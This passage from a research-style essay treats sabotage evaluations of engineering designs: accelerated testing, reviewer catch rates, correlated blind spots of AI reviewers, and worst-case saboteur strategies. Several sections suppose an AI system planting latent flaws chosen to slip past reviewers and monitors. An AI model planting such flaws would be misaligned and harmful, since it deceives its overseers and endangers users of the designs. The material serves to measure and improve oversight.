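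Harsh tests can also cause failures that would never happen in service. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of electromagnet insulation at five levels between 100 and 361 kilovolts per millimetre. The analysis left out the results at the highest level because a new kind of failure had appeared there, probably caused by heat that didn't build up at lower voltages. In a test of LEDs, the harshest combination of temperature and current also produced a new kind of failure, and the engineers' first estimates were physically impossible because they included those results. A less obvious error could easily lead a reviewer to reject a sound design, which would count as a false alarm in a sabotage evaluation.

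Several mechanisms can also contribute to one measured change. In a recorded talk on accelerated testing of materials, Michael Sepe points out that heat-ageing protocols are based on the unstated assumption that the mechanism under study causes every change in a material's properties. If another reaction with a different activation energy causes part of the change, the predicted life will be wrong even if every measurement is accurate.

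Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Modeling of Single-Sided Aluminized Polyimide Films during Storage*, studied how storage on the ground before launch corrodes the thin aluminium layer of a film that helps spacecraft reflect heat. They exposed twelve samples to each of eight combinations of temperature and humidity, and every twelve hours they measured how much sunlight the film absorbed. Higher temperatures sped up the damage until about 64°C, then appeared to slow it down. One explanation, from earlier research on aluminium, is that a second, denser oxide forms above about 60°C and protects the metal.

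Chen and colleagues compared a model that includes this switch with an ordinary one that assumes heat always has the same kind of effect. The ordinary model fitted the test data almost as well, with a typical error only about 1% larger. They then used both models to predict the reliability of film that spends ten months of each year in a warehouse and two months outside it in the heat. The ordinary model predicted a reliability above 0.9 after five years, while the model with the switch predicted one near zero. The ordinary model had averaged the rapid corrosion at moderate heat with the slower corrosion at high heat, so it underestimated the damage during the hot months.

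Nobody has checked these predictions against film that spent five years in storage. The evidence for the slowdown is also inconclusive, because the 90% interval for the effect of heat above the switch just includes zero. The researchers could not vary temperature while keeping humidity constant, so the two effects are hard to separate. But the comparison shows that a model can fit an accelerated test well and leave the prediction for normal conditions almost entirely uncertain.

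### Tests that only provoke weaknesses

Highly accelerated life testing, or HALT, is used to find weaknesses in a design rather than to measure how long a product will last. Engineers expose the product to severe combinations of stresses, such as vibration and temperature cycling, to see what breaks. They then look for the cause, decide whether the same failure could happen in service, and change the design if it could. They can't convert ten hours survived in HALT into years of service, because the stresses needn't follow any model that links them to normal use. In a later paper, Meeker lists attempts to predict life from HALT among the major pitfalls of accelerated testing.

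A reviewer looking for sabotage can use HALT without naming the failure mechanism beforehand. But HALT is best at finding parts that are already weak, and a flaw that makes a seal age twice as fast might have no effect during a few days of shaking. A failure in HALT also needs careful interpretation, because it might never occur in actual use. Escobar and Meeker mention a costly effort to remove one such failure mode.

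A harsher test may also miss the condition that reveals a flaw. In *Wrong Method*, Porter describes valves that failed at one temperature but worked well at any other, higher or lower. A test at one or two fixed temperatures would have missed the problem. Porter, who managed engineering development at a testing company, recommends varying all the stresses randomly and at the same time. As a toy example, suppose a valve fails only within a 5-degree band of a 150-degree range. One temperature chosen at random has a 1-in-30 chance of falling in the band, while 100 chosen independently have a 97% chance of including at least one that does. Random variation works only if the engineers vary temperature and the valve fails quickly once it reaches the band.

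### Measuring the decline before the failure

A pass/fail test records only whether a part has failed, while degradation measurement tracks something that changes on the way to failure, such as the thickness of a corroding wall. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines failure as the first moment when the degradation D(t) reaches a chosen threshold D₀. For example, telecommunications lasers need increasing current to produce the same light, and engineers in one study counted a laser as failed once the current had risen by 10%.

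Measuring drift during an accelerated test can expose a latent flaw before anything breaks. Suppose, with toy numbers, that a pump's control board fails when its output has drifted by 10%. After 1,000 hours at 125°C, a good board has drifted by 3% and a flawed one by 6%, so both pass. If the drift is steady and the acceleration factor is 78, the good board will last about 30 years in service and the flawed one about 15. If the design life is 20 years, the measurements give a reviewer a reason to reject the flawed board that the pass result alone does not.

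The estimated life depends on the shape of the drift as well as on the acceleration factor. If drift grows with the square of time, the sound board's 3% drift implies a life of 16 years. If it grows with the square root of time, as light output changed in Escobar and Meeker's LED example, the same reading implies 98 years. Repeated readings during the test can help distinguish these curves, though the curves may look similar early on.

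*Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) shows mathematically that assuming the wrong class of degradation curve leaves an error that more data can't remove. It also finds that with fewer than 20 examples, a simple model of the wrong class can outperform a more complicated, correct one. A reviewer with three specimens may therefore be right to prefer a straight line, but should give its prediction a wide margin.

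Standard practice doesn't always provide that margin. LED packages often last more than 60,000 hours, so manufacturers routinely use the LM-80 test, which ages them at constant stress and measures their decline. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual extrapolation assumes the same failure mechanism at every stress level, and that applying an acceleration factor gives a single estimate for normal conditions with no measure of uncertainty.

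Degradation measurement works only if the flaw affects the quantity that engineers measure, and by more than the measurement error. In the spacecraft film, that error was about 4% of the starting value, partly because people probably didn't position the film identically each time. A single reading would not reliably detect a smaller change. Some measurements also destroy the specimen. Measuring the strength of an adhesive bond requires pulling it apart, so each specimen provides only one point on the curve. Some failures, like the one caused by the Boeing 787's software counter, have no physical precursor to measure.

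### Which errors better testing can remove

Accelerated tests have these problems, but without them many slow flaws would go undetected until service. The US National Academies note that developmental testing is typically too short to find some design flaws, and that accelerated testing can find them sooner if engineers do it properly. Several of these problems have specific remedies.

Physics-of-failure analysis helps engineers avoid applying an acceleration factor to the wrong mechanism. Caruso and Dasgupta (1998) use this approach in *A Fundamental Overview of Accelerated-Testing Analytic Models* and warn that there are no "magic" models for estimating life. An engineer starts with the materials and the service environment, works out which reactions could weaken the part, and chooses a test for each. The engineer then examines the broken specimens to see whether they failed in the way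 expected in service. This would expose a failure caused by the test itself, but a reaction that nobody thought of would still go untested.

By testing at several stress levels, engineers can measure the activation energy instead of assuming it, and can find where the mechanism changes. Chen and colleagues could detect the switch near 64°C because they had tested film above and below that temperature. However, failures are scarce near normal conditions. In one test of an electronic device that operates at 10°C, none of 30 units failed at that temperature, while 10 of 100 failed at 40°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C and 14 of 15 at 80°C. Escobar and Meeker say that analysts can usually detect only the most serious errors in a model from such data, which typically provide no useful information about errors close to service conditions.

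One recommended check is sensitivity analysis, in which engineers repeat the calculation with other plausible assumptions. For a type of spring, changing the assumed relationship between compression and life cut the predicted number of cycles until 10% had failed from 900 million to 84 million. The data favoured the longer estimate but couldn't rule out the shorter one. A reviewer can do the same analysis without any new tests, and should be suspicious of a design that meets its required life under only one of the plausible assumptions.

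Testers who compare the design with a sound twin don't need to know the exact acceleration factor. If a flaw makes the same reaction run twice as fast, the flawed part will fail in half the time at every temperature, whatever the activation energy. The comparison is less reliable when the flaw adds a different reaction. At 125°C the seal with the 0.3 eV flaw would break at the same time as its twin, but at 85°C it would break after 2.1 years and the twin after 3.8 years.

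The organisers of a sabotage evaluation can build each case as a matched pair, with a sound and a flawed version of one design that perform alike in the nominal case. They can then check beforehand whether a given accelerated test separates the two. A reviewer in a real company can use an earlier model with a good service record as a rough substitute for the sound version. If the old control board drifted by 3% in an oven test and lasted 20 years, and the new one drifts by 6% in the same test, the reviewer has good reason to investigate before calculating any acceleration factor.

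## How does the catch rate change when reviewers must anticipate the failure condition?

To catch a latent flaw, a reviewer has to choose a check that exposes it, such as a fatigue test or time in a humid oven, and then work out from the results what is wrong with the design. The catch rate depends on how often reviewers do both.

Suppose the organisers sort the planted flaws into classes by the kind of condition that reveals them. Class k makes up a share w_k of the flaws, and the shares add up to 1. The anticipation probability a_k is the chance that a reviewer includes a revealing condition for a flaw in that class. The conditional detection probability d_k is the chance that the reviewer identifies the flaw once the condition is in the check. If reviewers find flaws only through their revealing conditions, they catch a share a_k × d_k of class k, and the catch rate for the whole set is

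C = Σ w_k × a_k × d_k

where Σ means adding up the classes. The next table works through this with toy numbers. Reviewers always check the nominal case, so a is 1 for flaws that appear there.

| Flaw class (toy example) | Share w | Anticipation a | Detection d | Catch rate in the class | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90% | 63.0 points |
| Rare load | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 32% | 4.8 points |
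| Fatigue | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21% | 2.1 points |
| Degradation | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12% | 0.6 points |

The overall catch rate is 70.5%, but nearly all the catches are flaws that a routine check would reveal. The rate is 25% for the three latent classes together and 12% for degradation flaws, the class a well-informed saboteur would choose.

Poor anticipation limits what better analysis can achieve. Even if reviewers recognised a degradation flaw every time they ran the right test, they would catch only 20% of these flaws. They would catch 60% if they always ran the right test but recognised flaws no better than they do now.

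If reviewers were twice as likely to anticipate the conditions that expose degradation flaws, they would catch twice as many flaws in that class, but the overall catch rate would rise by only 0.6 points. Raising detection of nominal flaws from 90% to 95% would add 3.5 points, so a firm that judged its reviewers by the overall rate would spend its training money on nominal flaws.

Average catch rates from real experiments can also hide types of error that reviewers often miss. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that people found an average of 60% of the errors in nine spreadsheet inspection experiments, which had more than 1,000 participants in total. But among 14 errors of varying complexity, half had detection rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%. According to the article, omissions are especially hard to detect when they come from misinterpreting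 the situation. Severity also affects detection. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers, and almost every AI system tested detected blatant errors more often than subtle ones.

### Finding a flaw without its revealing condition

Reviewers can also spot some flaws directly in the drawing, for example from an odd dimension. Let b_k be the chance that a reviewer identifies a flaw in this way after failing to find it through its revealing condition. The catch rate in class k becomes

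c_k = a_k × d_k + (1 − a_k × d_k) × b_k

Setting b to 0.1 for every class in the toy example raises the catch rate for degradation flaws from 12% to 21%, and the overall catch rate from 70.5% to 73.5%. A modest ability to spot odd features therefore helps most with the flaws that reviewers are least likely to anticipate.

*Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) distinguishes self-checking, detailed checking by an independent engineer, and overview checking. A detailed checker follows the designer's calculations and so may miss a load case that the designer left out. An overview checker judges whether the result looks reasonable as a whole, and could object to a thin wall without knowing which load case is missing. Overview checking wouldn't help much with a flaw that leaves the design looking normal, such as a seal material that ages twice as fast as usual.

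### Why five reviewers may do little better than one

Adding reviewers seems an obvious remedy for a 12% catch rate. If five reviewers work independently, and a flaw counts as caught when any one of them identifies it, all five miss a degradation flaw with a probability of 0.88⁵ = 53%. They therefore catch 47%. But suppose all five work from the same list of conditions. The list includes a revealing condition 20% of the time, and when it doesn't, nobody finds the flaw. Their catch rate is

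0.2 × (1 − 0.4⁵) = 19.8%

No number of reviewers using that list could catch more than 20%. Two reviewers with independent lists would already catch 23%.

The order of work also matters. Suppose the five reviewers write their lists separately, combine them, and then all check every condition. At least one reviewer will have thought of a revealing condition 67% of the time, and five people checking it would almost certainly identify the flaw.

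| Reviewers (toy degradation class) | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12% |
| Five with one shared list | 20% |
| Five with separate lists, working separately | 47% |
| Five who write separate lists and then combine them | 67% |

The last figure is optimistic because it assumes that the lists are independent and that everyone has time to check every condition. Still, it suggests that a team should avoid agreeing on a list too early.

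Majority voting would catch far fewer degradation flaws than one reviewer alone. If at least three of the five independent reviewers had to identify a flaw before anyone acted, they would catch 1.4% of these flaws. But acting on any single report produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound designs, five independent reviewers will together flag 41% of them. A team can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding to a report with a further test instead of rejecting the design.

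Reviewers may share a list because their employer gives them one, or because they trained on the same textbooks and standards. A written list can also make its own gaps harder to notice. In *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagrams had between four and eight branches, including one for "all other problems". Both students and experienced garage mechanics were quite insensitive to what was missing. The participants were judging the diagrams rather than looking for a fault, so the study doesn't show how many conditions a mechanic would name without a list. But it is a good reason to ask reviewers for their own ideas before showing them a checklist.

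Shared misses don't require any contact between reviewers. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed a similar problem in software, where engineers may run several separately written versions of a program so that a fault in one does no harm. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* explains, the heart of their idea is that some inputs are harder to process correctly than others, so a randomly chosen program is more likely to fail on them. Flaws vary in difficulty in the same way. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular flaw, two reviewers both miss it with a probability of q². Averaging over all the flaws gives

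average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

When some flaws are harder to find than others, multiplying reviewers' average miss rates underestimates how often they all miss the same flaw. In the toy example, one reviewer misses 29.5% of all flaws. Multiplying gives 8.7% for two reviewers, but calculating each class separately and adding the results gives 17.7%. For five reviewers, multiplying gives 0.2%, while the correct figure is 7.9%, about 35 times as high. Virtually all the flaws that all five miss are latent, though latent flaws are only 30% of those planted. These figures assume that reviewers are independent within each class, and a shared list would raise the joint miss rate.

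The same arithmetic applies to backup systems. *Reasoning about the Reliability* warns that if a safety system has two different channels and each fails once in 1,000 demands, it would be wrong to claim that both fail together only once in a million. It also offers some support for diversity, since Airbus flight-control systems use diverse software and have apparently had no critical failure in long service. In structural engineering, *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability* treats design checking as a series of trials and likewise calls the classical assumption of independence restrictive.

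Inspection records give only loose evidence of how often human reviewers miss the same errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that software inspectors find 40–60% of errors working alone and 70–80% in groups. If each inspector finds half, a group would do about as well as two independent inspectors, who would find 75%. But *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* puts the rate for lone software inspectors at only 20–40%. At 30%, it would take about four independent inspectors to find 75%, so a group of four that found that many would show no sign of missing the same errors.

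### Shared blind spots among AI reviewers

The evidence of overlap is stronger for AI systems, though it comes from other tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. Their main group consisted of five models, each with two styles of prompt, making ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. They calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

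n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each 91–93% accurate, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, with a correlation of 0.56. In the toy degradation class, sharing one list gives the reviewers' misses a correlation of 0.55. The close match is a coincidence, but the toy example suggests how much benefit a correlation of that size can remove.

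The figure of 3.5 judges describes how much information the average vote contains. Hossain and colleagues say that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, and it also can't predict how often at least one of ten reviewers would think of corrosion. Judging a pair of responses doesn't require searching for missing conditions, so the correlation in a design review could be higher or lower.

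Models' errors overlap similarly on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using a different kind of AI system as the second judge may not help either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were still correlated with those of models built specifically for making decisions.

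When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An AI reviewer might approve a design that neglects a load case if it would have overlooked the same case as the AI designer. A sabotaging AI system might also be able to predict what a reviewer based on a similar model would miss. Both are inferences from multiple-choice tests, which don't show how large the effects would be for engineering designs.

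A weaker reviewer may be worth adding if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was still more accurate than the mixed group's, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. But a search for latent flaws needs only one reviewer to think of the right condition, so differences between reviewers should matter more than in a vote.

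Reviewers who deliberately specialise can catch even more flaws together than independent reviewers with the same average catch rate. Suppose that half of a set of flaws involve fatigue and half involve degradation, and that one reviewer catches 40% of the fatigue flaws and none of the others, while a second does the reverse. Each catches 20% of the whole set, and two independent reviewers with that rate might be expected to catch 36% between them. The specialists catch 40%, because neither spends effort on flaws that the other would find. The advantage grows with more specialists and more classes of flaw.

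The process industries have changed the review method as well as the reviewers. Chemical plants commonly use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies prompts such as "more" or "less" to each part of a process and asks what could go wrong. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* notes that accident investigations have found hazards that such meetings missed. Its case study compares real HAZOP reviews in the oil and gas industry with a "cold eyes" review that used structured what-if questions. A design team is likely to gain more from a second review that starts from different questions than from going through the same list again.

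### What does the saboteur know?

The toy example's overall catch rate of 70.5% is an average-case figure. It assumes that flaws occur in the proportions shown in the table, regardless of what reviewers check. That is reasonable for honest mistakes if the proportions are right, and it can also hold for a saboteur who knows nothing about the review.

The worst-case catch rate is the rate for the class of flaw that reviewers catch least often, here 12%. It assumes that the saboteur knows which class that is and can produce a working flaw in it. A saboteur who could see the list of conditions for a particular review would do better still, because they could choose a flaw whose revealing condition was not on the list, so reviewers could not find it through that condition.

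A game-theoretic catch rate assumes that both sides adapt. The saboteur knows how often reviewers check each kind of condition, but not which ones they will check this time, and the reviewers choose their habits with that in mind. In the toy example, the anticipation probabilities of the three latent classes add up to 0.9, so a reviewer considers 0.9 relevant conditions per design on average. Suppose that reviewers can move this effort between classes at no extra cost. If they concentrate on one class, the saboteur will choose another. Their best policy is to make all three equally unattractive, so that a × d has the same value v in each:

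v/0.8 + v/0.7 + v/0.6 = 0.9, which gives v = 0.207

Reviewers would then anticipate rare loads 26% of the time, fatigue 30% and degradation 35%. The saboteur would face a catch rate of 20.7% in every latent class, compared with 12% in the weakest class before. The average-case rate would fall from 70.5% to 69.2%, so a review manager who looked only at the average would reject the change even though it raised the worst-case rate from 12% to 20.7%.

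| Saboteur (toy example) | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Chooses flaws in the proportions in the table | 70.5% |
| Avoids nominal flaws and chooses evenly among the other classes | 21.7% |
| Knows which class reviewers catch least often | 12% |
| Knows reviewers' habits after they have spread their effort to counter this | 20.7% |

In this version of the game, every missed flaw counts as equally bad. If a degradation flaw caused a slow leak and a rare-load flaw brought down a building, reviewers should put more effort into rare loads, and the saboteur's best choice might no longer be the class with the lowest catch rate. The game also assumes that thinking of a corrosion mechanism takes no more effort than thinking of a storm, which may well be wrong.

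In the toy example, a saboteur needs little knowledge to lower the catch rate. If it knows only that reviewers always check the nominal case, and chooses evenly among the latent classes, the rate falls from 70.5% to 21.7%, about five sixths of the fall to the worst case. The rest of the fall requires knowing the exact weakest class, and one objection to worst-case figures is that saboteurs lack this knowledge. An AI system might have no record of past reviews to learn it from, and the human saboteur in the game run by Shenoy and colleagues predicted reviewers' success only moderately well.

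A better objection is that a saboteur who knows that reviewers seldom consider slow degradation may still be unable to produce a working flaw of that kind. Some attempts will do no harm, and others will fail a routine test. If an evaluation's organisers supply working flaws from every class, they remove this difficulty, and its worst-case rate would exaggerate the danger from a saboteur who can't produce them.

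A worst-case catch rate also depends on how finely the organisers divide the flaws. Suppose the degradation class is half corrosion, which reviewers anticipate 40% of the time, and half a rarer mechanism that they never anticipate. Splitting the class leaves the average anticipation probability at 20% but lowers the worst-case catch rate from 12% to zero. In small samples, chance can also lower the measured worst case. If reviewers catch 20% of the flaws in each of ten classes, and the organisers run 20 reviews per class, there is a 51% chance that at least one class will have a measured catch rate of 5% or less. The organisers can avoid this error by using one batch of reviews to find the weakest class and a fresh batch to measure it.

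Average-case rates have the opposite weakness, because they may reflect only the mix of flaws that the organisers happened to plant. With the same skill, the toy reviewers would catch 39% of a set with equal numbers of flaws from each class, but 87% of a set in which 95% of flaws were nominal and the other three classes made up 2%, 2% and 1%.

Spreadsheet researchers may have met this problem. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes a test with 97 errors that people had made naturally. Thirty-three inspectors found 56% of the errors, while two checking programs flagged only about 0.5%. In earlier studies with planted errors, such software had found 50–80%. One explanation is that most of the planted errors were of kinds the programs were designed to find, whereas 84% of the natural errors were mistakes in planning. The test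 counted only errors that the programs flagged automatically, and left out features such as maps of the spreadsheet's structure, so part of the gap may come from the way the software was used. Even so, the software's catch rate on planted errors was a very poor guide to its performance on natural ones.

Griffin, Makins and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) found a comparable sensitivity in systems that watch AI agents for harmful behaviour. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* reports that the way evaluators select attacks can greatly change a monitor's measured miss rate.

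Organisers can avoid part of the dispute by publishing the catch rate for each class of flaw alongside the headline rate. A reader who expects mostly honest mistakes can then weight the classes accordingly, while a reader worried about a capable saboteur can look at the lowest rates. A single average would give the second reader very little information, because nobody knows how a real sabotaging AI system would divide its flaws among the classes.

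### Measuring anticipation by telling reviewers the condition

A low catch rate for a class can mean that reviewers didn't think of the condition or that they didn't recognise the flaw. The organisers can separate the two by telling some reviewers which condition to check. This makes a equal to 1, so their catch rate measures d alone. A second group reviews the same designs without the hint, and its catch rate measures a × d. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an estimate of a. The two groups need to be different people, because reviewers can't forget the hint once they have seen it.

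Suppose that 100 reviews with the hint catch 60 degradation flaws and 100 without it catch 12. The estimate of a, the anticipation probability, is then 12/60 = 0.20. Because this depends on only 12 successes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.35, a threefold range even with 200 reviews. Evaluators should also estimate a separately for each class. Combining all four toy classes gives catch rates of 85% with the hint and 70.5% without it, which implies an anticipation probability of 83% and hides the 20% for degradation.

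A hint can change how long reviewers spend on a condition, as well as which conditions they consider. Someone told that humidity is the issue may spend the whole session on it, whereas a reviewer who thought of it unprompted might have given it ten minutes among many other checks. Suppose that unprompted reviewers anticipate the condition 20% of the time and, when they do, find the flaw 40% of the time, but that reviewers given the hint find it 60% of the time because they spend longer on it. The unprompted catch rate is then 8%, and dividing it by 60% gives an estimate of 13% for a, below the true value of 20%. The organisers can reduce this error by listing the revealing condition among several plausible ones, so that reviewers have to divide their time.

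Differences in skill can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose one reviewer in five is a corrosion expert who always thinks of the condition and finds the flaw 90% of the time. The others never think of it, but find the flaw half the time when told. The unprompted catch rate is 18% and the prompted rate is 58%, so the estimate for a is 18/58, or 31%, although the true figure is 20%. This happens because the reviewers who anticipate the condition are also better at finding the flaw once they know the condition.

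Flaws that reviewers notice without the condition raise both rates, and distort the ratio. With b at 0.1, the toy reviewers catch 20.8% of degradation flaws without the hint and 64% with it. Simple division gives 0.325. Subtracting b from both rates first removes the distortion:

a = (0.208 − 0.1) / (0.64 − 0.1) = 0.20

To estimate b, the organisers could ask a third group to point out anything that looks wrong in the drawings, without running any load cases or tests.

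A more direct method is to ask reviewers, before they begin, to list the conditions they intend to check, and then count how often the lists include one that would expose the flaw. This avoids the division. But asking for a list may prompt reviewers to think of more conditions than they usually would, so the organisers should compare their catch rate with that of reviewers who were not asked for one.

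Either method needs a rule for deciding what counts as anticipation. The flawed toy bracket from the opening example breaks at 15 kN, so a reviewer who thinks of a shock load but enters 14 kN still hasn't included a revealing condition. Suppose reviewers think of a shock 80% of the time but make it severe enough in only half of those cases. Their anticipation probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as for a group that thinks of a shock only 40% of the time but always makes it severe enough. The first group needs better load data, and the second needs to consider shock loads more often.

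## What can be inferred about conditions that no test has reached?

In a sabotage evaluation, the organisers know which condition reveals each flaw, so they can count how often reviewers think of it. Someone reviewing a real design doesn't know which conditions would reveal a flaw and may have only a list of passed tests. From those passes, the reviewer can put an upper limit on how often the design is likely to fail, but only in conditions like the ones tested.

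Suppose a design fails in a share p of the conditions it meets in service, and engineers test it in n conditions picked at random from service. It will pass every test with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible after n passes:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 passes and no failures, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the design's chance of failing a test is below 1%, because a design with a higher chance would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. By the same rule, showing with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine.

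The bound applies to the average failure rate across the tested conditions, so it can hide a weakness in any one of them. Suppose a bracket passes 3,000 random tests, of which 1% are hot. The overall failure rate is below 0.1%, but only 30 tests were hot, so the bracket could still fail in up to 10% of hot conditions. If none of the tests were hot, the passes would put no limit on the failure rate in hot conditions.

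### A billion hours without a failure

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a target of one failure in a billion hours for catastrophic failure conditions in civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini consider this target reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

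*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testing to this standard would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

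Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut: fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first and sixth fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The most dangerous bugs tend to appear early because they cause failures often, and each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

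Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked how confident an observer with no prior knowledge should be after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of surviving for as long again as it has already run. For a 95% chance, the observer needs a failure-free record 19 times as long as the period ahead, so 20 years of service would require 380 years of testing. A part that wears out is harder to predict, because its failure rate rises with age and its early years are a poor guide to later ones.

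In mechanical engineering, one severe test can cover many milder conditions, an advantage that programmers mostly lack. A bracket that holds at 25 kN, for example, will normally hold at 17 kN. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this inference requires an identifiable stress and a system whose behaviour changes smoothly with it. Many latent flaws meet both requirements, including the toy bracket's weakness under shock. The Boeing 787's counter and the valve that failed at only one temperature did not, and overloading either would have given false reassurance.

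Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but think their basic message still holds. With enough simulated hours, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges its results are correct. The fast16 malware, for example, would have corrupted a billion simulated tests as easily as one. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because how strong a claim testing can support depends on the system and on what else is known about it.

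### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a design before they test it, such as how similar designs performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, and its result is the least favourable conclusion that any prior distribution consistent with that statement would give.

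Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They wanted to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if assessors are already 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if they are only 10% confident.

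These figures follow from a short formula. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and p the rate that the assessors want to rule out. In the least favourable case, all the remaining doubt sits just above p, where failure-free miles are least able to remove it. The number of miles needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

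The method never supports a claim that the rate is below ε, however many miles the car drives, because the assessors offered no evidence about such rates.

Even a prior that looks harmless can affect how many failure-free tests a reliability claim needs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared a standard prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely with conservative priors that only partly agree with it. Supporting the same claim took 4,602 demands without a failure under the standard prior and between about 39,000 and 52,000 under the conservative ones. Their calculation assumes independent tests, and they note that small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

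Prior evidence can also help when conditions change. Zhao and colleagues considered moving the car to a second city after 69 million safe miles in the first. If the assessors are certain that the second city is no more dangerous, they need no more miles. If they are 99% sure, they need 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, they need 170 million more. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses the same approach for a car that moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer. Moving the toy bracket from a cool site to a hot one calls for a similar judgement. Years of safe service at the cool site are of little use to a reviewer who can't say how much the heat might increase the risk.

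Sabotage weakens this kind of argument, because a prior of 90% usually comes from the record of similar designs by people who were trying to make them work. That record doesn't apply to a saboteur's design, even if the design comes out of the same process with the same paperwork. In the self-driving example, lowering prior confidence from 90% to 10% makes the required test seven times as long.

A company can gather some evidence after release while limiting the harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which safe operation on a small scale builds the confidence needed for a larger one. This works for flaws that appear within months. If a bracket corrodes through in its twelfth year, the company would find out in time only if it had released the first brackets many years before the rest.

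### Searching for conditions that nobody has listed

Structured hazard analysis replaces the question "what have we forgotten?" with many smaller ones, as the prompts in a HAZOP study do. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team starts from the components and lists how each could fail, what would happen next, and how anyone would notice. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team starts from the losses it wants to prevent, then asks in what circumstances it would be dangerous for each control command to come too early, come too late, last too long or not come at all.

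These methods tend to find different conditions. Suppose the toy bracket's adhesive pad softens when a cooling valve opens late. An FMEA might list "pad softens" without connecting it to the valve, because the valve works but receives its command late. FMEA also usually examines one failure at a time, so it can miss a shock that is dangerous only to a corroded bracket. An STPA would be more likely to find the late command, but might miss corrosion. All three methods depend on what the team knows about the materials and the site.

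Combinations of conditions quickly become too numerous to test. Ten factors, such as temperature, age and shock, with three levels each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 load cases. But about 15 well-chosen cases can include every pair of levels from different factors at least once, because there are only 405 such pairs and each case contains 45. Testing these cases would reveal the corroded bracket's weakness under shock, provided that the levels are severe enough. If the flaw also needs heat, it depends on three factors. There are 3,240 combinations of levels from three different factors, and each case contains 120, so 15 cases cover at most 56% of them.

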